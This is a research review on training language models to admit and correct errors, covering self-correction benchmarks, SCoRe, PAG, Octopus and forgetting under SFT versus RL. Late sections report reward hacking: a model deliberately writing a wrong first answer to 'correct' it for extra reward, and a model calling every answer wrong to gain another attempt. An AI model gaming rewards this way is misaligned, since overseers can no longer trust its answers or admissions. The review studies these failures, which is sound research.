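They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia dataset. When all the targets were true answers, the model made up more answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, and the model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Admissions of error may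 work the same way. If a developer attaches them to errors that the model can't tell apart from its correct answers, the model will probably learn to admit errors at a fixed rate, regardless of what it said.

RL had the same weakness. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, a guess could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" earned 0, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model had a better than 60 percent chance of being right, and it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

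These results weaken Schulman's contrast between imitation and RL. Imitation taught a model when to express doubt if the targets matched its knowledge, and RL with badly set rewards taught it to guess. To match targets to a model's knowledge, a developer has to sample the model's answers, but someone other than the model can still write the targets.

Later work suggests that much of the damage is to what models express. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that once a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the new answer in unrelated contexts, and gives over-generalisation as a possible cause.

 

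Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset, after which it often made up answers to unanswerable questions. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Probes trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned model had apparently kept the distinction but stopped acting on it.

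Shi and colleagues also found that honesty rebounded after only 60 training steps on examples of appropriate refusal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was partly just refusing more of everything. In their final results for that kind of training, the overall score for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. The probe result is more convincing, though a probe can also pick up on how the questions are worded. If that result is right, a few honest demonstrations, whoever wrote them, might restore honesty that earlier training had suppressed.

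### Staying close to the starting model

The remaining argument is that on-policy training changes a model less and so does less damage to what it already knows. In honesty training, that knowledge includes the beliefs the model is supposed to report.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with RL. They didn't penalise the RL models for moving away from the starting model. They tested all of them on six unrelated benchmarks. When SFT and RL models did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models had lost some, with the largest losses after maths training.

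The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier.

To find out why RL changed the model less, researchers compared four methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained the model on its own samples, and two used fixed outside data. In each pair, one method learned from both right and wrong answers, and the other only from right ones. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

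Sampling keeps a model close to where it started, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has wrongly answered "Sydney" and a user asks whether that was correct. It replies "Yes" six times in ten, "No, that was false" three times and "I was wrong" once. RL that rewards any admission can remove "Yes" and rescale the rest, giving the two admissions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If SFT instead moves all the probability to a stock admission that the model used once in ten thousand replies, the divergence is 9.2, although both models now always admit the error. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that always gets the reward.

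Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference in forgetting between SFT and RL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, using correct replies from a 70-billion-parameter model for SFT. SFT improved the target task by 11.1 percentage points but lowered scores on other tasks, including two safety tests, by an average of 38.5 points. RL improved the target task by 14.6 points without lowering scores on the others. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, so they also attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data.

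But on-policy data may not be necessary. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully correct labels closest to the starting model's own outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. Text from another source could therefore be safe if it is close to what the model would have written. Mixing in old material may help too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which SFT on new data alone drives the weight on old behaviour to zero. If a fifth of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps a weight of one fifth.

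Researchers also disagree about whether KL divergence explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same Qwen model on science questions and found that the RL version kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT version, despite a larger KL divergence. It also shared more of its active internal components with the starting model (about 68 percent, compared with 52 percent for SFT). However, they ran RL on top of the SFT model, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods directly.

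On-policy data can also fail to prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either RL or on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra feedback. With a fixed teacher, self-distillation raised accuracy on a maths test from 32.7 to 56.4 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for RL. After all four stages, the self-distilled model's maths accuracy had fallen to 34.4 percent, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9 percent, below its starting level of 48.9 percent. When the teacher was updated quickly during training, the model collapsed. RL finished above the starting model in every category. The student wrote its own text in all of these runs, so the difference between self-distillation and RL must come from how each method scored that text.

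None of these experiments trained a model to be honest. Training on a few hundred short dialogues may also cause much less forgetting than a full course of training on maths or coding. As with on-policy distillation, staying close to the starting model can preserve a dishonest habit.

### Predictions for the three kinds of data

| Argument | Own errors | Supplied errors | Honest demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
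| Learning signal | Useful if the model would defend the error | Little use if the model already admits them | Useful where the model would otherwise lie |
| Knowledge mismatch | Low risk if admissions follow the model's belief | Low risk if the model knows the right answer | High risk if the writer knows more or less than the model |
| Staying close to the starting model | Small change if the model also writes the admission | Large change if the model learns to produce the error | Smaller change if the wording is close to the model's own |

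If the developer masks the error turn, the model doesn't learn to produce the error, whether it is the model's own or supplied. The third argument then gives no direct reason to prefer the model's own errors, and what matters is who wrote the admission. A stock admission can change the model as much after its own "Sydney" as after a supplied "Perth".

The first and third arguments also conflict, because the replies with the largest gradients are the ones furthest from what the model normally writes. Rare honest replies from the model itself are a possible compromise. If the model admits an error one time in twenty, the initial gradient from training on that admission is 0.95, close to the maximum. Moving all the probability to that admission gives a KL divergence of 3.0, compared with 9.2 for the one-in-ten-thousand stock phrase. A developer could find such replies by sampling many times,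 but if the model never admits the error, the first admission has to come from another source.

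## Measurements of how models treat their own errors and other people's errors

A model that already admits supplied errors has little to learn from training on them, so it matters how models treat wrong answers before any honesty training. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), the main measurement, tests whether a model fixes an error more often when the error comes from a user than when the same words appear in the model's own turn.

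### One error in two places

Each test item pairs a question with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the external condition, the user's message contains the wrong answer and the model replies to it. In the internal condition, the model's own turn already contains the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. A second model judges whether the final answer is right.

Let E be the share of errors that a model fixes in the external condition, and I the share it fixes in the internal condition. Then:

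blind spot = (E − I) / E = 1 − I/E

If a model fixes 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot is zero if the model fixes the same number in both places, and negative if it fixes more in its own turn.

Tsui built three datasets and tested 14 open models that answer without first writing out long reasoning. The percentages below are averages over those models.

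| Dataset | Number of errors | Type of error | Fixed in the user's message | Fixed in the model's turn | Fixed in the model's turn after "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | One-step slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | A mistake that a language model inserted into a school maths solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Realistic wrong steps in harder maths solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

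The average blind spot was 64.5 percent, but models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout fixed 97.6 percent of the one-step slips in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, fixed 0.4 percent. Tsui also tested Claude Sonnet 4, whose blind spot ranged from 33 to 57 percent across the three datasets.

### Why Tsui supplied the errors

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. If the model made the error itself, lack of knowledge is always a plausible explanation, since it has just got the question wrong. Researchers can instead supply an error and use the external condition to test whether the model can recognise it. If it can, a failure to correct the same error in the internal condition suggests that the model isn't using what it knows. Supplying the errors also lets researchers test every model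 on the same ones.

The drawback of supplying an error is that it may look unlike anything the model would write. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting text in a different style into a model's reasoning can hamper its recovery, even when the text contains no wrong claim. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

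Tsui also tested three small models on errors they had made naturally and failed to catch. When the same errors came from a user, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Each sample had only 76 to 274 errors, and the lowest figure has a margin of error of 3.4 points.

These percentages can't be compared with the 64.5 percent because they measure different things. The blind spot is the share of recognisable errors that a model misses in its own turn. The check on natural errors uses only errors the model has already missed, so I is zero and the formula would give 100 percent however many of them the model caught when they came from a user. Tsui instead reports E itself, as a lower limit on how many of its own errors a model knew enough to catch.

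A fairer comparison takes only the errors that a model failed to correct in its own turn and measures the share it would catch in a user's message. On PRM800K-SC, the published accuracies imply that this share is at least 51 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and at least 16 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For the errors these models made themselves on ProcessBench, another set of maths problems, the shares are 6 and 10 percent. The questions differ, so authorship doesn't explain the whole gap, and the gap is small for Llama. But these models seem not to recognise most of their own errors even in a user's message, which suggests that the errors are honest mistakes.

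Models may correct a smaller share of their own errors as they improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. A simpler explanation is that a stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its errors are only on hard ones. Under either explanation, a fixed set of supplied errors becomes less representative of a model's own errors as the model improves.

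### Missing corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to SFT data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the data rarely includes a mistake followed by a correction. Synthetic training data reflects the same preference.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that include mistakes and corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent, from about 90 percent to 22 percent. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors the model fixed in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. The drop in the blind spot somewhat overstates the improvement in self-correction, because the model also became worse at fixing a user's errors on two of the three datasets, which lowers the blind spot under the formula. On GSM8K-SC, the share of the user's errors it fixed fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent.

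More than 98 percent of the traces were not about maths, but most of the test questions were, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correction rather than mathematical facts. A comparison run suggested that the corrections accounted for much of the effect, although the remaining text still rejected wrong multiple-choice options, which is similar to correcting errors.

The traces came from Hugging Face's *Mixture of Thoughts*, a collection of 350,000 checked traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so both the mistakes and the corrections were off-policy for Llama. A model can therefore learn from another model's corrections to correct errors in its own turn, at least when the errors it is tested on are also supplied to it.

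The result may not carry over to errors the model makes itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to correct artificial errors and found that the skill weakened considerably on the models' own errors. DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes while trying to solve a problem, whereas Wu and colleagues inserted the errors used in training. The two studies also tested different things, so they don't settle which kind of error is better to train on.

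The blind spot can also be reduced without training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong answer, the average blind spot across the 14 models fell by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. This is good evidence that the models already had much of the ability to correct their errors but weren't using it. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, however, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one. In earlier self-correction experiments, models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones when asked to correct themselves.

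Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Averaged over the three datasets, it fixed 4.5 percent of errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 79.3 percent with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4 percent with reasoning on. Many reasoning models learned to correct themselves through RL, but two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 of R1's traces also had blind spots 84.1 percent smaller than those of the models Tsui compared them with. All the reasoning models in these tests date from 2025.

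### Role and authorship

The model wrote neither copy of the error in the benchmark. The copies differ only in role, the label that marks text as the user's or the model's, so the 64.5 percent figure measures the effect of role and not of authorship.

Tsui looked for this effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. Tsui found a "conversational-role direction" that separates errors in the user's turn from errors in the model's turn. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui shifted its activity towards the pattern for a user's error, without changing any text.

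On GSM8K-SC, moderately shifting Llama's activity along this direction raised the share of errors it fixed from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect, and a shift in the opposite direction reduced the share to zero. The direction was derived from GSM8K-SC alone, but shifting along it also worked on the other two datasets, except for Qwen on the one-step slips, where there was little room to improve. Even with the shift, Llama fixed far fewer errors than the 65.2 percent it fixed when they appeared in a user's message, so the direction explains only part of the gap. The word "Wait" hardly changed the activity along this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

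In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of role with a stricter measure, which counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning. In some runs, they also added an identical copy of the claim as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

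With the best choice of role, the correction rate showed a statistically significant increase in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 tasks. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, the rate was 16.7 percent with no added copy, 33 to 40 percent when brackets or other unlabelled markers set the copy apart, and 70 percent when the copy was labelled as memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so pointing to the error does not fully explain the gain.

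Even without the relabelling, the models often reached the right final answer but never mentioned the wrong claim. Role affected whether they admitted the error more than whether they corrected it. Tsui found a large effect of role on final answers, whereas Chen, Su and colleagues found no significant effect. Their instruction to check may explain the difference, because Tsui did not prompt models to recompute anything.

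Reasoning models again had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time in a small check of 57 trials, and gpt-oss-20B improved only slightly from a starting rate of 76.7 percent. Qwen3-30B, a partial exception, started at 53.3 percent and gained 30 points from the memory label but almost nothing from the other labels.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models judge edits to their own drafts differently from edits to another model's drafts. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the fault. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation.

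Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3 percent of the valid fixes to their own work, while other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the models showed no clear tendency to defend their own work. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other models were much stricter than the rest. The models also only had to accept a fix, not find the error, so they could still overlook errors in their own work that nobody has pointed out.

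This makes supplied errors look more useful for honesty training than the coverage argument alone suggested. A developer who puts "Perth" in the model's turn reproduces the effect of role, even though the model would never have written that answer. But "Perth" can't reproduce the difficulty of an error that the model doesn't recognise.

### A theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They ask whether a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or fades as the model writes. To measure this, they multiply together the effects of each step to get a matrix and compute its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error then never fades. They report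 ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31 for two models with blind spots above 60 percent, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two with blind spots below 10 percent.

The argument has serious gaps. The proof treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state, but in Tsui's test both are fixed text. The theory also holds that a word like "Wait" works if its effect exceeds a threshold:

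κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The models with a blind spot are those with ρ of 1 or more, and for them the threshold is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but their own theorem implies there is no blind spot at that value. Their derivation also arrives at the condition that the effect must be below the threshold, then reverses it without a valid reason. The reported correlation could still be real, but the theory doesn't explain it.

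### Uncorrected errors and lies

A model that fails to correct an arithmetic error isn't necessarily lying. Nobody in Tsui's test asks whether the answer was true, and the model has no reason to mislead anyone. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues' broad definition might count it as a lie if the model knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and still gives 3 as its final answer. But the benchmark doesn't measure what the model believes when it answers, and a model that followed the preceding text would get the same score.

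The blind spot also counts right final answers, not admissions, so a model that switches to 2 without comment passes.

A direct question can produce a very different result. GPT-4.1, for example, already admitted inserted errors before SRFT, though it wasn't among Tsui's 14 models and the questions were different. A model could still have a large blind spot when nobody asks about an error and none when a user asks "Was that correct?" Training such a model to point out its errors unprompted could help more than training it to answer that question.

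## Reinforcement learning for self-correction

The claim that a model should learn corrections on its own errors rests largely on maths and coding experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which barely helped, and then developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which trains a model on the errors it makes during training.

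In their tests, a model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether to change anything. A second attempt helps on average only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

### Fine-tuning on corrections

The starting model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, was 11.2 percentage points less accurate on its second attempt than on its first, across 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

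Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of SFT, both using only text that Gemini 1.5 Flash had written. For STaR, they sampled pairs of attempts, kept those in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, and trained on them, repeating the process three times. For Pair-SFT, they joined a wrong answer to a separately sampled right answer to the same problem, as if the second corrected the first, and trained once. They also tested each method with added examples in which both answers were right.

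| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change (points) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
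| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems. In every STaR example the model changed its answer, so it couldn't learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding right-to-right examples mostly fixed this, but it stopped the Pair-SFT model from correcting anything. Pair-SFT's gain of 1.8 points amounts to nine problems. Pair-SFT did better than the starting model mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

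### Old errors and new errors

To find out why Pair-SFT did so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked how well the model corrected both a fixed set of first attempts written by the starting model and new attempts it had just written itself. Over training, it got better at correcting the fixed set, even on problems outside the training data, but substantially worse at correcting its own new attempts.

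This is the main evidence for distribution shift in self-correction, but the "off-policy" errors came from an earlier version of the same model. Suppose a model's usual wrong answer for Australia's capital is "Sydney" before training and "Melbourne" afterwards. A training file full of "Sydney" would teach it to correct a mistake it no longer makes. The test shows that a model's errors can go out of date, but it doesn't compare them with errors written by people or other models.

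Harder errors probably don't explain much of the decline. The new errors could also have been harder if training had removed the easy ones, but the Pair-SFT model got 52.4 percent of its first attempts right, almost the same as before training.

In their coding experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python tasks and tested how well it could repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. It repaired 47.3 percent of them before training, 59.8 percent after Pair-SFT and 60.6 percent after SCoRe. On the HumanEval test, where each model had to revise its own programs, accuracy rose by 12.2 points between attempts with SCoRe and fell by 1.8 points with Pair-SFT. Pair-SFT improved the model's repair of PaLM 2's programs, but the improvement didn't carry over to the model's own programs.

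These two tests differ in more than who wrote the program. All of PaLM 2's programs were faulty, so the model never had to decide whether one needed fixing. We can partly correct for this by looking only at the HumanEval problems that each model first got wrong. The starting model fixed 17 percent of them, Pair-SFT 10 percent and SCoRe 32 percent. Pair-SFT seems to have made the model worse at fixing its own errors, although HumanEval has only 164 problems and the drop from 17 to 10 percent amounts to six programs.

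### Behaviour collapse

In on-policy training, the model practises on the errors it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran ordinary RL over two attempts, sampling both from the current model and rewarding only the second. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow because the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

They call this behaviour collapse. The model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with minor edits or none. Their SFT models did the same.

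Collapse happens because two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. A model that says "Sydney" and then "Canberra" gets a reward of 1, and so does a model that says "Canberra" twice. Only the first strategy helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong. On-policy data can't fix the collapse, because once the model nearly always repeats itself, its samples contain few corrections for RL to reinforce.

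### The two stages of SCoRe

In Stage I, SCoRe rewards only the second attempt and holds the first attempt close to the starting model:

maximise E[ r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(π(· | x₁) ‖ π_ref(· | x₁)) ]

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, y₂ is the second attempt, x₁ is the problem and π_ref is the starting model. The weight β₂ is 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for code. A much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to both attempts. The β₂ penalty makes the first attempt hard to improve, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the second. It also keeps the model making roughly the same errors as before, so it has something to correct.

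Stage II lifts the strong penalty and rewards both attempts:

maximise E[ Σᵢ ( r(yᵢ) − β₁ · KL(π(· | xᵢ) ‖ π_ref(· | xᵢ)) ) ], for i = 1, 2

The weight β₁ is 0.01, and x₂ is everything the model has read by its second attempt. To discourage collapse, Kumar and colleagues add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is 10. The second attempt then earns r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁):

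| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Canberra | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Sydney | Sydney | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, so a right first answer earns more than a wrong one. If the first attempt were also credited with the second attempt's reward, the model would get the most reward by deliberately answering "Sydney" and then correcting it, because a correction earns 11 in total and two right answers earn only 2.

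The bonus, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a reward for progress, doesn't change which second answer is best. Once the model has written its first answer, r₁ is fixed, and the second reward equals 11r₂ − 10r₁. A right second answer therefore gets 11 more reward than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was, compared with 1 more without the bonus. Either way, changing an answer raises the expected reward only if the new answer is more likely to be right than the old one. The bonus probably helps by giving the second attempt much more weight than the first attempt and the KL penalty.

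In some SCoRe experiments, Kumar and colleagues had the model correct first attempts sampled from the starting model as well as its own fresh ones. They report that this can help substantially when training data is limited, especially in Stage II.

### Results and ablations

On MATH, SCoRe's final accuracy was 64.4 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for the starting model's first answers. Better first answers account for 7.4 points of that difference and corrections for 4.4.

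SCoRe's change in accuracy between attempts was 15.6 percentage points better than the starting model's, mostly because it changed right answers to wrong ones on 14.4 points fewer problems. It fixed wrong answers on only 1.2 points more problems, but it had fewer to fix, and the share it fixed rose from 9.5 to 14.5 percent. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors.

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method and repeated the MATH test:

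| Version | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| RL on a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Kumar and colleagues take the last row as a sign that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction. But STaR also discards failed attempts, while RL learns from them, so the two methods differ in more than the age of their data. They didn't run the cleaner experiment of replacing the model's fresh errors with old ones, or with another model's, while keeping everything else in SCoRe the same.

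### Replications and rivals

Later researchers had to rebuild SCoRe because Google DeepMind's code wasn't public. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared its version with plain two-attempt RL on three small models. On one maths test, the two methods gave almost the same final accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B (63.9 and 64.0 percent) and Llama 3 8B (35.2 and 35.4 percent). Averaged over four maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.6 points between attempts with SCoRe and 1.1 with plain RL, but the final accuracies were only half a point apart. As Kumar and colleagues had found, plain RL made the 1.5B model stop changing its answers, but the model lost little accuracy as a result.

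In Jiang and colleagues' own method, PAG, the model first judges whether each of its answers is right, then revises only those it judged wrong. Each accurate judgement earns a reward. PAG had the highest final accuracy on all three models, by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

In one of their ablations, the reward for the second attempt also counted towards the model's judgement of its first answer. The model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another try. A developer who rewards a model for what follows an admission of error could get false admissions in the same way.

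*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested whether SCoRe, which trains a model to reconsider its answer after a neutral instruction, also helps when someone argues with the model. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B with SCoRe, which raised its average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks from 53.3 to 55.3 percent. They then presented it with arguments from 17 challengers, mostly other models. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, it ended on the right answer 49.1 percent of the time, down from 53.3 percent before training.

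Their alternative has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the argument holds, and answer again. RL rewards a correct final answer and an accurate judgment, with equal penalties for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a valid challenge. When challenged, the trained model kept its correct answers 88.9 percent of the time. But when it was wrong and the challenger was right, it accepted the challenger's answer 53.3 percent of the time, down from 84.1 percent. Its overall accuracy after a challenge still rose from 63.5 to 75.8 percent, because it was right more often than its challengers.

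Abbasloo and Cheng also replaced the model's own counterarguments with those of a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy on the nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points, compared with 5.9 when the model wrote its own, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. So it made little difference which model wrote the counterarguments, at least when the smaller model had written the answer they argued against.

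### Corrections built from the model's own samples

In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how rarely RL produces corrections to learn from. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text. Even with a prompt that encouraged self-correction, fewer than 1 percent of its samples turned a wrong answer into a right one.

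Their method, Octopus, builds the missing examples. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. A program then pairs every first answer with every second answer, which gives 64 pairs, and selects a balanced set of successes and failures, giving priority to successes that start with a wrong answer. If one response says "Sydney" twice and another says "Canberra" twice, one of the new pairs is "Sydney", then "Canberra".

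Pair-SFT builds its examples in a similar way, but from samples taken once before training, while Octopus takes new samples throughout training. Octopus's examples are still not strictly on-policy, because the model wrote the second half of an example after a different first answer from the one it now follows.

Octopus averaged 71.7 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 percent without recombination and 68.6 percent with randomly paired halves. The best ordinary RL run reached 70.7 percent, though training took longer.

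Ding and colleagues also saw a model exploit a reward for self-correction. They gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.75 for two right ones. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, write a wrong first answer on purpose and then "correct" it. In their setup both answers are part of one response, so the reward for the correction also reinforced the deliberate error. Abbasloo and Cheng report the same exploit in their own code.

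The reward in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) creates a similar incentive in theory. For two attempts, it equals γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁), so correcting a wrong answer earns 1, while two right answers earn only γ, a discount factor normally below 1.

Ding and colleagues removed the incentive by masking the first answer, so that early in training the model learns only from its second. Later, it also learns from the first, but only when both answers are right or both are wrong. Honesty training could need the same protection. If admitting an error is rewarded more than giving a right answer and confirming it, a model may learn to make errors in order to admit them.

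Octopus starts with a short round of SFT to teach the format. Qwen3-VL-8B made the errors in the SFT data, and Ding and colleagues tried taking the corrections either from the same model or from a larger one that could see the right answer. RL worked better afterwards with the larger model's corrections. They attribute this to training on its own corrections making the model's samples too uniform for RL to improve it much. This favours the DAgger arrangement, in which the learner makes the error and an expert writes the correction.

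SFT on a model's own errors can also work better than Kumar and colleagues' results suggest. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, sampled answers from a model and checked them. After each wrong answer they inserted the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over", and had the same model continue. They kept about 6,000 examples with a right final answer, including some in which the model rephrased an answer that was already right. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths and coding benchmarks:

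| Training | Source of the training text | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| SFT on demonstrations | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| SFT on right answers only | The model itself | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| RL | The model itself | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| SFT on errors and revisions | The model itself | 57.6% | 50.3% |

Training on the model's own correct answers worked better than training on DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations, and adding the model's errors and revisions helped further. Part of the training included the error text in the loss, which did not harm accuracy. A second phase of on-policy self-distillation raised the scores to 60.3 and 51.5 percent.

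These results don't show that the models learned to notice their errors. When He and colleagues tested revision directly, they told the model whether its first answer was right, which SCoRe's instruction doesn't do. With that feedback, the trained Qwen model gained 5.0 points from revising, compared with 1.1 before training.

### How reasoning models learn to correct themselves

Reasoning models usually learn self-correction as a by-product of training, in which developers sample long chains of thought from the model and reward those that end in a right answer. According to Ding and colleagues, this reward gives no direct signal about how to recover from an error. Other models learn to correct themselves by imitating the text that reasoning models produce.

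Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how much these corrections contribute. They collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models and looked at what each model wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90 percent of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The checks took up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

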